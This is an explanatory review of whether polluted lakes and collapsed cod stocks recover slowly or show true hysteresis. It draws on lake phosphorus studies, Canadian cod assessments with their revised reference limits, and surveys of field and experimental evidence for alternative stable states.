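At Rostherne Mere, a fairly deep lake in England, phosphorus fell at least threefold after the sources were reduced, but algae did not decline. Twelve years later the water still held more than 0.15 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, most of it as dissolved phosphate that the algae had not used. Schindler infers that light was limiting their growth. Algae that have more phosphorus than they can use do not decline when they lose some of the excess. He expects little change in degraded lakes until total phosphorus drops below about 0.05 milligrams per litre.

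A lake in this condition can seem unable to recover even if it has no second stable state. Managers see no benefit from a large cut because phosphorus is still so plentiful that adding or removing some does not affect the algae. In Rostherne Mere, phosphorus was slowly falling when the record ended, so algae may have declined since. Brian Moss, the ecologist who monitored the lake, could not continue after he retired, but he suspected that fertilizer from surrounding farms would keep phosphorus unacceptably high.

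In Little Mere, a shallow lake also in England, algae had not measurably declined twelve years after phosphorus input fell. Phosphorus was still high and showed no downward trend. Schindler suggests that the sediment was recycling large amounts of nutrients. The lack of recovery could be hysteresis or an unusually long delay, and twelve years is too short to tell, since ordinary recoveries take 10 to 15.

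### Phosphorus in farm soil

A lake can also remain polluted because its nutrient input has hardly fallen. Lake Mendota, in Madison, Wisconsin, receives water from a mostly agricultural watershed, where farmers have long applied more phosphorus in fertilizer and manure than their crops remove. Carpenter's forecast that recovery could take up to a thousand years comes from a 2005 model of this lake. By comparison, people took only 60 years to put many lakes on course for eutrophication, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

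In a separate study, also reported by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Carpenter's student Bennett calculated that if farmers stopped over-fertilizing immediately, phosphorus in the watershed's soil would take more than 260 years to return to its 1974 level. Researchers at the university's Nelson Institute estimated that halving the phosphorus in cropland soil would lower the lake's summer phosphorus by only a quarter.

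These forecasts are uncertain. Schindler cites Carpenter's much shorter estimate of several decades for a heavily fertilized Wisconsin watershed to reach a new steady state. The time depends largely on how fast soil washes off the fields, and Carpenter considers reducing erosion the most useful step. Farmers can therefore shorten the wait by keeping phosphorus on the land, although it would remain in the soil.

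Paul Hanson and his team simulated large cuts in the phosphorus entering Lake Mendota from the land and found five phases of recovery, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024). In the model, the water became noticeably clearer right away as cleaner water replaced the old. Progress then slowed sharply because the sediment released its phosphorus only gradually. Even with no phosphorus input at all, algae and water clarity took decades to return to their original condition, and oxygen in the deep water took a century.

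Hanson thinks the stall after the early gain may be a step towards recovery. The nutrients stored in the soil matter more than the stall to the effect of acting late. Each further year of over-fertilizing adds to these nutrients, which leave the soil far more slowly than they build up, so each year of delay postpones recovery by more than a year, even where the lake eventually recovers.

### Do shallow lakes have two states at all?

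Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns...* that shallow lakes, the textbook example of alternative stable states, do not have them. This is the most serious challenge to the standard account. They analysed 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and North America, all with a mean depth under 3 metres, and used chlorophyll-a, a pigment in algae, to measure how green each lake was.

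According to the theory, a shallow lake with roughly 0.05 to 0.2 milligrams of phosphorus per litre should be either clear or green, with nothing in between. A single summer's data cannot settle whether this is true, because ice cover, weather and swings in fish numbers scatter the points widely. Averaging several years for each lake removes much of that scatter. If there are two states, the averages should separate into two clouds, and if there is only one, they should close in on a single line. Davidson and colleagues turned this into three tests, comparing single years with three-year and five-year averages:

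| Test | If lakes have one state | If lakes have two states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in algae that nutrients explain | rises with longer averages | does not rise |
| Errors left over after fitting one line | one peak | two peaks, clearer with longer averages |
| Spread of algae levels across lakes | one peak | two peaks, clearer with longer averages |

The researchers first ran the tests on simulated lakes, some with one state and some with two, to confirm that the tests could tell them apart. The real lakes matched the one-state simulation on all three tests. In the five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80 percent of the variation in algae. Some lakes had unusually little algae for their phosphorus, but a shortage of nitrogen could explain that without a second state.

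Davidson and Sayer report that sediment records from three shallow lakes show decades of gradual biological change before the plants disappeared, with no clear sign of a sudden shift.

This is strong evidence against a large, common split between clear and green lakes, but it is limited. Only 99 of the 902 lakes had enough data for a five-year average. When the researchers restricted the data to a middle range of nutrients, where two states are most plausible, 27 lakes remained. They still saw no second peak, but they acknowledge that larger errors made it harder to draw conclusions. In the main two-state simulation, green lakes also had more than three times as much algae as clear lakes with the same nitrogen, so the tests might miss a smaller difference between the two states.

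The choice of algae as the measure also matters. In Lake Veluwe, algae fell promptly with phosphorus, while plants and water clarity lagged well behind. Once the plants and mussels returned, the lake had less algae for the same amount of phosphorus, but the main difference was in the cloudiness caused by suspended mud, which chlorophyll does not measure. A lake could therefore show hysteresis in its plants and clarity and still fall close to the line that Davidson and colleagues found.

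Their tests also compare algae with the phosphorus already in the water, but in the lake model the gap is between the phosphorus entering a lake and the phosphorus in its water. If recycling from the mud kept a lake polluted after its input fell, the lake would have high phosphorus and plenty of algae, so it would still fit the line. Jeppesen and colleagues' comparison of inputs with lake phosphorus is better evidence on recycling, and it also mostly points to delay. Based on the two studies, slow recovery is the best default expectation for a polluted lake, though they don't rule out hysteresis in particular lakes.

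Other researchers still hold the older view. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, treats shallow lakes as the standard example of a system that tips. It cites a sediment record in which a lake flickered between clear and turbid conditions for years before turning turbid for good, as a lake with two states would. It also describes an experiment in Wisconsin in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake until its food web shifted. The experiment shows that a lake's food web can change abruptly, but it does not test whether cutting nutrients reverses a collapse caused by nutrients. *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds* reports a second state in artificial ponds, which researchers can control much better than lakes but which lack the sediment that builds up over decades. In contrast to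 these papers, a follow-up by members of Davidson's group, *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* (Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues, 2024), again links algae to nutrients over the long term.

Davidson and colleagues accept that plants clear the water and that algae shade plants out, but doubt that these feedbacks can hold a lake in one state for long when its nutrient level favours the other. Their result does not rule out long delays, and they cite other long-term studies in which fish and underwater plants took 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients. Long-lived fish, buried seeds and altered sediment prolong the effects of past pollution. Daniel Graeber, one of the researchers, concludes in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that only a lasting reduction in nutrients keeps a shallow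 lake clear.

### Sorting the lakes

By the definitions used here, the lakes fall out as follows:

| Lake | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, Constance | algae fell in step with phosphorus | slow recovery, at the fast end |
| Lake 304 | recovered rapidly, twice, after brief fertilizing | slow recovery, at the fast end |
| Most of the 35 lakes | phosphorus settled after 10 to 15 years | slow recovery |
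| Mendota | models predict decades to centuries | slow recovery, if the models are right |
| Veluwe | plants lost above 0.20 mg of phosphorus per litre, back below 0.10 | probably hysteresis |
| Rostherne Mere | phosphorus falling, algae unchanged after 12 years | undecided |
| Little Mere | algae unchanged after 12 years, no trend | undecided |

None of these lakes is a proven case of irreversible loss. To prove that a loss is irreversible, managers would have to keep phosphorus input near zero for longer than the mud takes to lose its phosphorus, which is rarely possible in a farmed landscape. Lake Mendota may come closest. In Carpenter's model, the lake could shift to a far more degraded state even if people stopped adding phosphorus immediately, because so much is already in the soil and has yet to reach the water.

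## Why did some fish stocks stay low after fishing was cut?

Boats kept catching some fish during bans on fishing collapsed stocks, the sea changed, and scientists revised both their estimates of the stocks and their definition of a healthy stock. This makes it harder to learn from these fisheries what happens once a pressure ends. In principle, they should provide a clearer test than lakes, because a government can ban fishing in a day, whereas phosphorus takes decades to leave farm soil.

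### Northern cod since 1992

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, fell through the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026*, 2026). The stock shrank by more than 90 percent in the early 1990s. Canada declared a moratorium in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs almost overnight (Forward, *In cod we trust*, 2026). A retired fisherman told Forward that people had expected the cod back "in a few years".

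Scientists track the stock by its spawning biomass, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. In 2005, thirteen years into the moratorium, it was only 26,000 tonnes. By 2017 it had reached 451,000 tonnes, according to *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025). That is a seventeenfold increase, or about 27 percent a year. Growth then stalled until 2024.

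Canada reopened the commercial northern cod fishery in 2024 with a quota of about 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 in 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Reported catches rose from about 13,000 tonnes in 2023 to 28,000 in 2025. In June 2026 the fisheries department announced that the stock was in its "healthy zone" and raised the quota by 55 percent, to just under 60,000 tonnes (VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026)).

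The recent biomass figures are less solid than they look. Each assessment re-estimates earlier years, and the last three disagree widely (thousands of tonnes):

| Year | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | – | 524 | 449 |
| 2026 | – | – | 542 |

Much of the difficulty in estimating the stock's size comes from tagging data. Scientists release tagged cod and count the tags fishers return. Catches have risen since 2020 but tag returns have not. This could be because the catch is a small share of a very large stock, or because fishers have stopped returning tags. The 2026 assessment leaves out tagging data from 2020 onwards, and nobody has yet explained the missing tags. Even at the lowest figure in the table, 284,000 tonnes, the stock would be about eleven times its 2005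 size.

### How much of the new status came from more fish?

The department sorts stocks into three zones. A stock is "critical" below a lower limit, where the department considers it to be suffering serious harm, "cautious" between that limit and an upper one, and "healthy" above the upper limit.

Until 2023, the lower limit for northern cod was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's 2021 assessment put the stock at 411,000 tonnes, or 0.52 times the limit, which implies a limit of about 790,000 tonnes. A review in October 2023 changed the limit to 40 percent of the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch. Measured against the new limit, the 2021 stock was at 1.16 times the limit. The department's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) attributes the better status to the lower limit, not to growth in the stock. The revised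 model showed slightly fewer cod than the old one.

The limit has kept falling since. The department defined an upper limit only in the 2026 assessment, at twice the lower one. Applying that rule to each earlier limit shows where the 2026 biomass of 542,000 tonnes would have fallen:

| Lower limit in use | Tonnes | 2026 biomass ÷ limit | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | about 790,000 | 0.69 | critical |
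| 2023 review | about 317,000 | 1.71 | cautious |
| 2024 | 276,000 | 1.96 | cautious, just short of healthy |
| 2025 | about 259,000 | 2.09 | healthy |
| 2026 | about 238,000 | 2.28 | healthy |

I calculated the limits marked "about" by dividing the department's biomass figures by its published ratios. The department's documents describe the pre-2023 limit as about 40 percent higher than the new one, which does not match those ratios. Between the 2021 and 2026 assessments, the ratio of biomass to limit rose from 0.52 to 2.28, a factor of 4.4. Estimated biomass rose by a factor of 1.3, and the limit fell to less than a third of its old value. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in biomass accounts for about a fifth of the improvement and the lower limit for the rest.

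That split understates the recent growth, because the 2026 assessment also lowered its estimates for earlier years. By that assessment's estimates alone, the stock rose from 1.2 times the limit in 2022 to 2.28 times in 2026, entirely because the amount of fish grew. So the new limit moved northern cod out of the critical zone, and growth then accounted for most of its move from the cautious zone to the healthy zone. The department's estimates show a 60 percent rise in two years, so Oceana Canada, a conservation charity, goes too far in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) when it denies any "meaningful increase in the amount of cod in the ocean". But it is right that the same amount of fish would have counted as critically depleted a few years ago.

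There was good reason to revise the limit, because the review had nearly thirty more years of historical data, which let scientists estimate how many young a given spawning stock produces. But the new limit depends on how fast cod grow and die. If the sea becomes worse for cod and more of them die of natural causes, the calculated ideal biomass falls, and the same number of fish can be rated closer to recovery. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned of this in *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024).

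The larger quota carries a moderate risk. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had recommended holding total removals, which include recreational and accidental catches, at 42,867 tonnes. The department's 2026 assessment puts the chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 at 21 percent with no fishing, 36 percent with removals of 42,867 tonnes, and 44 percent with 64,301 tonnes, which is close to what the new quota implies. At 64,301 tonnes, the chance of falling back into the critical zone by 2029 is only 5 percent, if the zone's upper limit and the stock estimate are both about right.

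### Neighbouring stocks that stayed low

The cod south of Newfoundland, in the area managers call 3Ps, responded quickly to their own moratorium. Spawning biomass was about 35,000 tonnes in 1993, when the ban began, and rose until the ban ended in 1997. The fishery then reopened, and the share of fish it killed rose sharply. By 1999 the stock was shrinking again. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026), spawning biomass has mostly been between 20,000 and 25,000 tonnes since 2009, although fishing has been very light since 2020. The assessment projected 26,700 tonnes for 2026, which is 40 percent of the lower limit, and noted that this figure was probably too high.

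*South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (Ardis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department said preliminary data put 3Ps cod at its lowest level in history and attributed this to record ocean temperatures. The evidence was incomplete because the main measure, spawning biomass, was unavailable for 2026, according to *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026). The text of Fagan's article says only that the stock is at "some of its lowest levels".

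Cod in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence did even worse. Canada closed that fishery in 1993 and later allowed only small catches, but the stock kept shrinking. A separate stock in the northern Gulf has been critical since 1990 and stood at 30 percent of its limit in 2025, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026). Cod off southwestern Nova Scotia were at 24 percent of their limit, according to the department's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026). A ban on fishing was evidently not enough for some of these stocks to recover, and researchers have proposed several reasons.

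### Poor breeding at low numbers

Fish in a small stock usually do well individually, because they compete less for food and space. An *Allee effect* is the reverse: each fish leaves fewer surviving young as the stock shrinks, for example because mates are harder to find. Biologists test for it with a curve that relates the number of young, R, to the spawning stock, S:

R = αS^δ/(1 + S^δ/K)

Here α and K are constants that set the curve's slope and height. Halving a very small stock halves the number of young if δ is 1, but cuts it to a quarter if δ is 2. Below some size, the young no longer replace the adults that die, and the stock shrinks even without fishing. The exponent δ has the same role as q in the lake model.

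Myers, Barrowman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 128 stocks and found it clearly in only three (*Population Dynamics of Exploited Fish Stocks at Low Population Levels*, 1995). In its 2023 review, the department fitted the curve for northern cod with δ free to vary and found little sign of an Allee effect. Since 2015 the stock has produced about 80 percent as many young as before the collapse, from far fewer spawners.

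Evidence of poor breeding at low numbers is stronger for the 3Ps stock, which the review contrasts with northern cod. Two studies published in 2022 pointed to this effect in 3Ps. The number of young fish reaching age two there has been below average since the early 1990s and is now about 30 million a year, compared with a long-term average of 73 million. But warmer water would have produced the same record if it had made breeding harder at every stock size. Few stocks spend long at very low numbers, so biologists have little data at the stock sizes where an Allee effect would appear.

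### Predators that a small stock cannot outgrow

If seals eat 5,000 tonnes of cod a year, they take 5 percent of a stock of 100,000 tonnes but half of a stock of 10,000. Predators with plenty of other food can stay numerous when cod become scarce, so the share of cod they kill can rise as the stock falls. When this happens, the stock must reach a certain size before its growth exceeds what predators take.

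The southern Gulf is the best-supported case. In *Continued decline of a collapsed population of Atlantic cod*, Neuenhoff, Swain and colleagues (2019) added grey seal predation to a population model of the stock. They estimated that seals played only a minor part in the original collapse but have caused most adult cod deaths since the late 1990s. In the model, the death rate from seals rises as cod decline, and the stock is likely to disappear unless there are far fewer seals. This conclusion depends on estimates of how many adult cod the seals eat, which are hard to obtain because diet samples cover only some places and seasons.

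Current evidence suggests that harp seals are not a major driver of the northern cod stock's total weight, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025). The 2023 review found signs that seals reduce the number of young cod, but the apparent effect was correlated with the climate, and the review could not separate the two with the available data. Other fish, including larger cod, eat about as much cod as they did before the collapse, which may also have slowed the stock's growth.

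### Prey that became competitors, and prey that vanished

Adult cod eat small fish such as herring, and some of those small fish eat cod eggs and larvae or compete with young cod for food. When adult cod are plentiful, they limit the number of small fish, which helps young cod survive. Once fishing removes the adults, the small fish multiply and can keep the cod from returning. This is a positive feedback, like the one between plants and algae in a shallow lake.

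Swain and Sinclair (2000), in *Pelagic fishes and the cod recruitment dilemma in the Northwest Atlantic*, found support for this in the southern Gulf, where cod produced more surviving young per spawner when herring and mackerel were scarce. That scarcity could help explain why cod bred so well in the late 1970s, after heavy fishing of both species, but a correlation over a few decades could also reflect changes in the water that favoured cod.

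Northern cod had the opposite problem, a shortage of prey. Capelin, the small oily fish they mainly eat, collapsed in 1991, just before the moratorium, instead of multiplying as the cod disappeared. Regular and colleagues estimated starvation from the body condition of cod caught in surveys. Their starvation index for adult cod rose about fivefold in the early 1990s, and later peaks coincided with periods when capelin were scarce relative to cod. The department estimated that capelin in 2024 were still at only about 10 percent of their earlier level.

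The strongest evidence for the capelin explanation is that capelin and cod both did better than the department forecast. In 2024 it expected capelin to stay scarce and gave the northern cod stock a 62 percent chance of declining by 2027 even with no fishing. A year later it again saw little potential for the stock to grow, because it expected capelin to decline. Capelin stayed near their highest level since the collapse, and cod increased. The department's model uses capelin to help estimate how many cod die, so its cod figures are not fully independent evidence, but research surveys also showed more bottom-living fish.

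### Smaller fish that mature earlier

Fishing removes large, late-maturing fish before many of them can breed. Fish that mature young and small leave more offspring in a heavily fished sea, so the stock may evolve in that direction. Small females lay fewer eggs, which can slow recovery. Natural selection may take many generations to reverse the change after fishing ends.

In *Maturation trends indicative of rapid evolution preceded the collapse of northern cod*, Olsen, Heino and colleagues (2004) found that cod were maturing earlier and at smaller sizes before the collapse, even after allowing for changes in growth. Cod have continued to mature early. Half of the females born from the late 1960s to the early 1980s were mature at about age six, and Regular and colleagues report that this age was mostly 4.8 to 5.7 for those born between 1990 and 2016. The stock still grew more than tenfold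 while cod were maturing earlier, so earlier maturity did not prevent recovery, though it may have slowed it.

Size has changed more in 3Ps, where cod aged six and over averaged 6.57 kilograms in the mid-1980s and 2.83 in 2021–25. Two explanations don't require genetic change. One is a shortage of food, as diet studies suggest, and the other is that more of the surviving fish now live close to shore, where cod grow more slowly.

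### Warmer water

Temperature has different effects on cod at the cold and warm ends of their range. The northern cod collapse coincided with extreme cold, and the warm phase that began around 2020 brought earlier plankton blooms and more food. South of Newfoundland, the sea has warmed since 1990, with record highs near the seabed in 2021 and 2022. Silver hake, which prefer warmer water, have overtaken cod as the most abundant predatory fish in the survey. They don't yet seem to have displaced cod directly, since the two species still overlap little in habitat and diet.

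If warming is holding down 3Ps cod, it has replaced fishing as the pressure on the stock, and the failure to recover is not hysteresis in response to fishing. In that case, the stock might have recovered if the sea had stayed as it was in the 1980s. The mid-1990s rebound fits this explanation, but it also fits an Allee effect that began only when the stock fell below its 1993 level. More years of light fishing in warm water will not distinguish between the two explanations.

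### Fishing that never fully stopped

The northern cod moratorium was never a complete ban. Inshore boats caught cod in most years. An official small-scale fishery ran from 1998 to 2002, and a limited commercial fishery and a recreational fishery opened in 2006. Reported catches were between 9,000 and 13,000 tonnes a year from 2016 to 2023. Recreational fishers, who don't have to report what they land, probably took about 2,000 tonnes more each year.

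Those catches killed few cod compared with other causes of death. Since 2004, fishing has killed less than 5 percent of older cod a year, while the average natural death rate since 1995 would by itself kill about 37 percent. Fishing may have mattered more in the first decade, when the stock was tiny. The stock grew quickly only after the government closed the inshore fishery in 2003, but natural deaths also fell at about that time, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the closure helped.

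The role of fishing in the collapse itself is also disputed. The department's model estimates that natural causes killed more than 90 percent of older cod a year at the worst point, around 1992 to 1994. Regular and colleagues acknowledge that unreported catches could account for some of these deaths, particularly if crews did not report the tagged fish they caught. Several independent studies have blamed illegal or unreported fishing for much of the loss. If they are right, natural causes killed fewer cod than the model estimates, and some of the apparent change in nature was unrecorded fishing.

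### What happened across many stocks

Hutchings (2000), in *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes*, argued that slow recovery is common. He compiled records for 90 stocks that had gone through long declines and checked their size up to 15 years later. Many stocks of cod, haddock, flatfish and similar species had recovered little or not at all after losing 45 to 99 percent of their breeding biomass. Herring and their relatives did better, possibly because they mature early and fishers can target them without catching much else.

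The study overturned a common belief that sea fish recover easily, but it could not show that feedback kept stocks low, because continued heavy fishing may also keep a stock low. The findings also depend heavily on the 15-year window. Northern cod, for example, would have counted as a failed recovery in 2007, before most of their growth.

*Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations* (Neubauer, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) tried to separate the effects of continued fishing from those of lost resilience. It modelled how recovery in 153 overfished stocks worldwide depended on fishing, the depth and length of the depletion, and the species. Most of the stocks could have recovered within about ten years if managers had cut fishing promptly and sharply. Moderately overfished stocks rebounded faster than expected. Long, intense overfishing delayed recovery and made its timing much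 harder to predict, especially in collapsed stocks.

This is the best general evidence on fisheries, and it shows that when managers cut fishing matters even without a second stable state. If they act early, they can expect the stock to recover within a decade or so, but if they act after a collapse, recovery may take ten years or forty, and they cannot predict which.

In *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019) argue for true hysteresis. In their model, fishing pushes a stock up or down, and temperature determines whether the stock responds smoothly or jumps between two states. They fitted the model to records of cod stocks across the North Atlantic, and for most stocks the version with jumps described the data well. They concluded that warming could make a return to former productivity improbable.

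This result is suggestive, but fishing, temperature and stock size all changed over the same few decades, and most stocks had collapsed only once. With data on one decline and little recovery, it is hard to use a statistical model to distinguish two stable states from a slow response, the problem Scheffer and Carpenter raised, or from a sea that can now support fewer cod.

### Was the change permanent?

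The northern cod stock grew more than tenfold after fishing fell, without anyone culling seals, restocking the sea or otherwise forcing it out of its low state. By the definitions used here, this is a slow recovery rather than an irreversible loss. It is still incomplete, because the 2026 biomass is about two thirds of the 1980s average, and the heaviest fishing came well before the 1980s.

The record cannot rule out hysteresis. In most years before the collapse, fishing killed more older cod than natural causes did, and afterwards it killed very few. Nobody tried a moderate cut, so nobody knows whether one would have been enough for the cod to recover. Earlier claims of a lasting regime shift are better supported for the ecosystem than for the cod. Capelin remain far below their old level, and the total weight of fish in the region has not returned to its level before the collapse. A shortage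 of prey can limit cod to a smaller population without creating a second stable state, and that limit appears to rise when capelin increase.

The southern Gulf cod may be a real case of irreversible loss. If Neuenhoff and colleagues are right, no cut in fishing can bring them back, because seals now kill them faster than they can multiply. Recovery would require some other change, such as a large fall in seal numbers. It is too early to say whether the loss in 3Ps is irreversible, and warming may keep the old conditions from returning.

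The return of the northern cod has also not restored the communities and industry that depended on it. The head of the fishers' union told Forward that the fish plant in Port Union, her hometown, employed about 1,000 people before the moratorium and 200 after it reopened to process shrimp. Many families moved to Alberta or Toronto, and in her view the community "just never recovered". In 2025 the province sold $708 million worth of snow crab and $62 million worth of northern cod.

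## How common is true hysteresis in nature?

Laboratory experiments have shown that some living systems have two stable states. Few cases outside the laboratory are well established, partly because hardly anyone has run a test that could distinguish hysteresis from slow recovery. Lake Veluwe, for example, is probably hysteretic, but nobody has pushed it into its murky state and back again to check.

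### What would prove it

To prove that a system has two stable states, researchers must show that it can settle into different lasting states under the same conditions, depending only on where it starts. To demonstrate hysteresis directly, they must also raise the pressure until the system collapses, lower it until the system recovers, and find that the two thresholds differ.

Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed 35 experiments that used one of four tests:

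| What the researchers did | Sign of two states | Two states found | Not found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised and lowered the pressure | thresholds differ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disturbed the system, then left it alone | it does not return | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Started copies from different points | they end up in different states | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Treated copies identically | they drift into different states | 3 | 1 | 1 |

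A state also had to last for at least one turnover, long enough for all the original individuals to have died and left successors. Otherwise a forest might look stable only because its trees had not died yet. Most of the inconclusive experiments ended too soon or had other serious flaws. An experiment on trees that live 200 years would have to last 200 years, but a few days may be enough for microbes in a flask. In a lake, one turnover of the algae may be too short a test, because algae live for days while the mud holds phosphorus for decades.

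Thirteen of the 21 conclusive experiments found two states. The proportion was much higher in the laboratory (10 of 12) than in the field (three of nine). Two of the field experiments used outdoor tanks or enclosures, and excluding them leaves two positive results out of seven. The only conclusive experiment that both increased and decreased the pressure used baker's yeast.

In one field case, Arctic salt marsh vegetation that geese had grazed heavily did not recover when the grazing stopped, probably because plants help maintain the soil they need. None of the six marine experiments found a second state, although three were inconclusive.

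The gap between laboratory and field has at least two possible explanations. Storms, seasons and migrating species may keep natural systems from settling into either state, making hysteresis rarer outdoors, or hysteresis may be as common outdoors but harder to detect. Schröder and colleagues could not tell which, and concluded that alternative stable states "should not be taken as a rule". Nor did a system's complexity predict whether it would have alternative states. Two experiments found alternative communities with only three species, while one with seven species found none.

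### Why snapshots of many sites can mislead

Because long experiments are difficult, many researchers instead survey a large number of sites at one time. If the sites fall into two clusters, such as clear lakes and green ones, that may suggest two stable states. Paige and colleagues point out that this inference holds only if the sites share the same conditions and each has had time to settle, neither of which is guaranteed in practice.

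Two clusters can also appear when every site is fully reversible. In the lake model, a lake with b = 0.66 has no hysteresis, but its phosphorus rises steeply over a narrow range of inputs. Suppose 100 such lakes receive inputs spread evenly from a = 0 to a = 0.202. About 62 will have a phosphorus level x below 0.4, 32 will have one between 0.8 and 1.2, and only six will fall in between. A survey would show a group of clear lakes and a group of green ones, but every green lake would turn clear if its input fell.

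Time series can mislead in a similar way. According to Schröder and colleagues, longer records show that the abrupt changes in the North Pacific that researchers often cite as regime shifts are part of a regular cycle lasting decades.

### What the surveys of field studies found

Capon, Lynch and colleagues (2015), in *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems*, searched for papers whose titles used terms such as "regime shift" and "threshold". They expected this to favour studies that reported sudden change. The search found 135 papers, 50 of which claimed evidence of sudden change in real ecosystems. Only 27 of these met basic standards, which excluded short experiments and studies that compared different places instead of the same place at different times. Nineteen of the 27 reported a non-linear change, including ten with possible hysteresis and two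 with irreversible change. Only five of the 19 continued after the pressure had ended, which is when hysteresis would show.

The best evidence came from shallow temperate lakes, but Capon and colleagues noted that the clear and murky states usually occurred at different nutrient levels, so these lakes did not show two states under the same conditions. Davidson and colleagues later found no sign of two states in lakes of this kind.

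A second pressure can also prevent recovery in a way that looks like hysteresis. If cloudy water kills a lake's plants, managers may clean up the water but keep its level artificially constant. Many water plants need the level to drop before their seeds can germinate, so they don't return. Their absence is not evidence of hysteresis, because one of the two pressures is still in place. The same may be true of cod south of Newfoundland, where the sea warmed after fishing was cut.

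In 2014, Mac Nally, Albano and Fleishman reported a similar search of the literature on estuaries and coasts in *A scrutiny of the evidence for pressure-induced state shifts*. They found 376 papers and kept 98 that claimed an abrupt change based on real data. Thirteen of these relied on data collected only once, and 74 did not mention feedback. Eight offered some evidence that a pressure had caused an abrupt change, but none showed convincingly that the change was irreversible, almost always because the pressure had never ended.

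In one of the eight, the pressure did end. Floods made a lagoon in the Rhône delta less salty for three years, and in the third year almost all its seagrass suddenly disappeared. Once the water became saltier again, the seagrass recovered slowly, taking three to four years to return to its former extent.

The two reviews are not fully independent, because Ralph Mac Nally worked on both and they applied similar standards. They also show that the evidence for hysteresis is weak, not that hysteresis is rare. A study that ends before the pressure is removed cannot provide evidence for or against hysteresis.

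Research since then has not closed this gap. *Tipping points in freshwater ecosystems* (Hernández Martínez de la Riva, Harper and colleagues, 2023) examined 221 cases. Researchers identified when the system tipped in almost two thirds of them, but looked at whether the change could be reversed in only 38, or 17 percent. At least 47 cases had less than a year of data. *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems* (Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues, 2026) still lists reversibility among its 18 priority questions, and notes that managers often try to prevent sudden shifts without knowing whether those shifts could be undone.

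### A search for thresholds in 4,601 results

In 2020, the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and his team gathered 4,601 results on the effects of pressures such as warming, fertilizer and fishing from 36 meta-analyses, which pool the findings of earlier studies. Each result was the natural logarithm of the ratio between a measurement in an ecosystem under pressure and the same measurement in a control. If plants grew equally well in both, the result was 0, and if they grew twice as much under pressure, it was about 0.69.

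The team then ran three tests on each meta-analysis. They first tested whether responses changed as pressure increased, and found a change in 23 of the 36. Second, they tested whether the spread of responses widened, because near a threshold some systems have crossed it and others have not. The spread changed significantly in eight cases, but only three fitted the pattern expected from a threshold.

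The third test, Hartigan's dip test, looked for two separate groups of responses, as two stable states would produce. It finds the single-peaked distribution that best matches the data and measures the largest gap between that distribution and the data. If the gap is too large to be chance, the data have at least two peaks. None of the 36 meta-analyses had a gap that large.

The main objection to such tests is that they can miss thresholds that differ between systems. Suppose ten lakes each turn green abruptly, the first at an input of 10 tonnes of phosphorus, the second at 20, and so on up to 100. Their average greenness rises in ten small steps, which looks gradual. The dip test might still separate the clear lakes from the green ones if they all changed by the same amount, but if some change a lot and others only a little, the two groups merge.

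Hillebrand's own simulations support the objection. His team built thresholds into artificial data, and the dip test missed them once the data included moderate random variation. The test for a widening spread also lost power quickly unless every system had the same threshold. A group of resilience researchers replied that the study therefore did not weaken the evidence for thresholds in individual ecosystems.

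The finding still matters to anyone trying to locate a threshold from pooled data, which seems nearly impossible. It is weaker evidence about hysteresis, because a reversible lake can have a steep threshold, and Hillebrand's tests compared weaker pressures with stronger ones without following any system as its pressure fell. *Special feature*, a collection of papers on long-term ecological records, responds to Hillebrand with sediment records of several past ecosystem reorganizations. Those records are evidence of large changes in response to outside forces, but such changes can occur without hysteresis.

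### Kelp forests and savannas

Kelp forests are among the strongest candidates for two stable states in the wild. Sea urchins can graze a forest down to a barren, which is rock with little on it but urchins and a hard crust of algae. The urchins then eat young kelp before it can grow back. Capon and colleagues cite a 2004 review of marine experiments that concluded that kelp forests and barrens meet strict criteria for alternative stable states. It found only limited evidence for coral reefs and rocky shores, where few researchers had run suitable experiments. A year later, Schröder and colleagues found no marine experiment with a positive result, so the case for kelp is good but not settled.

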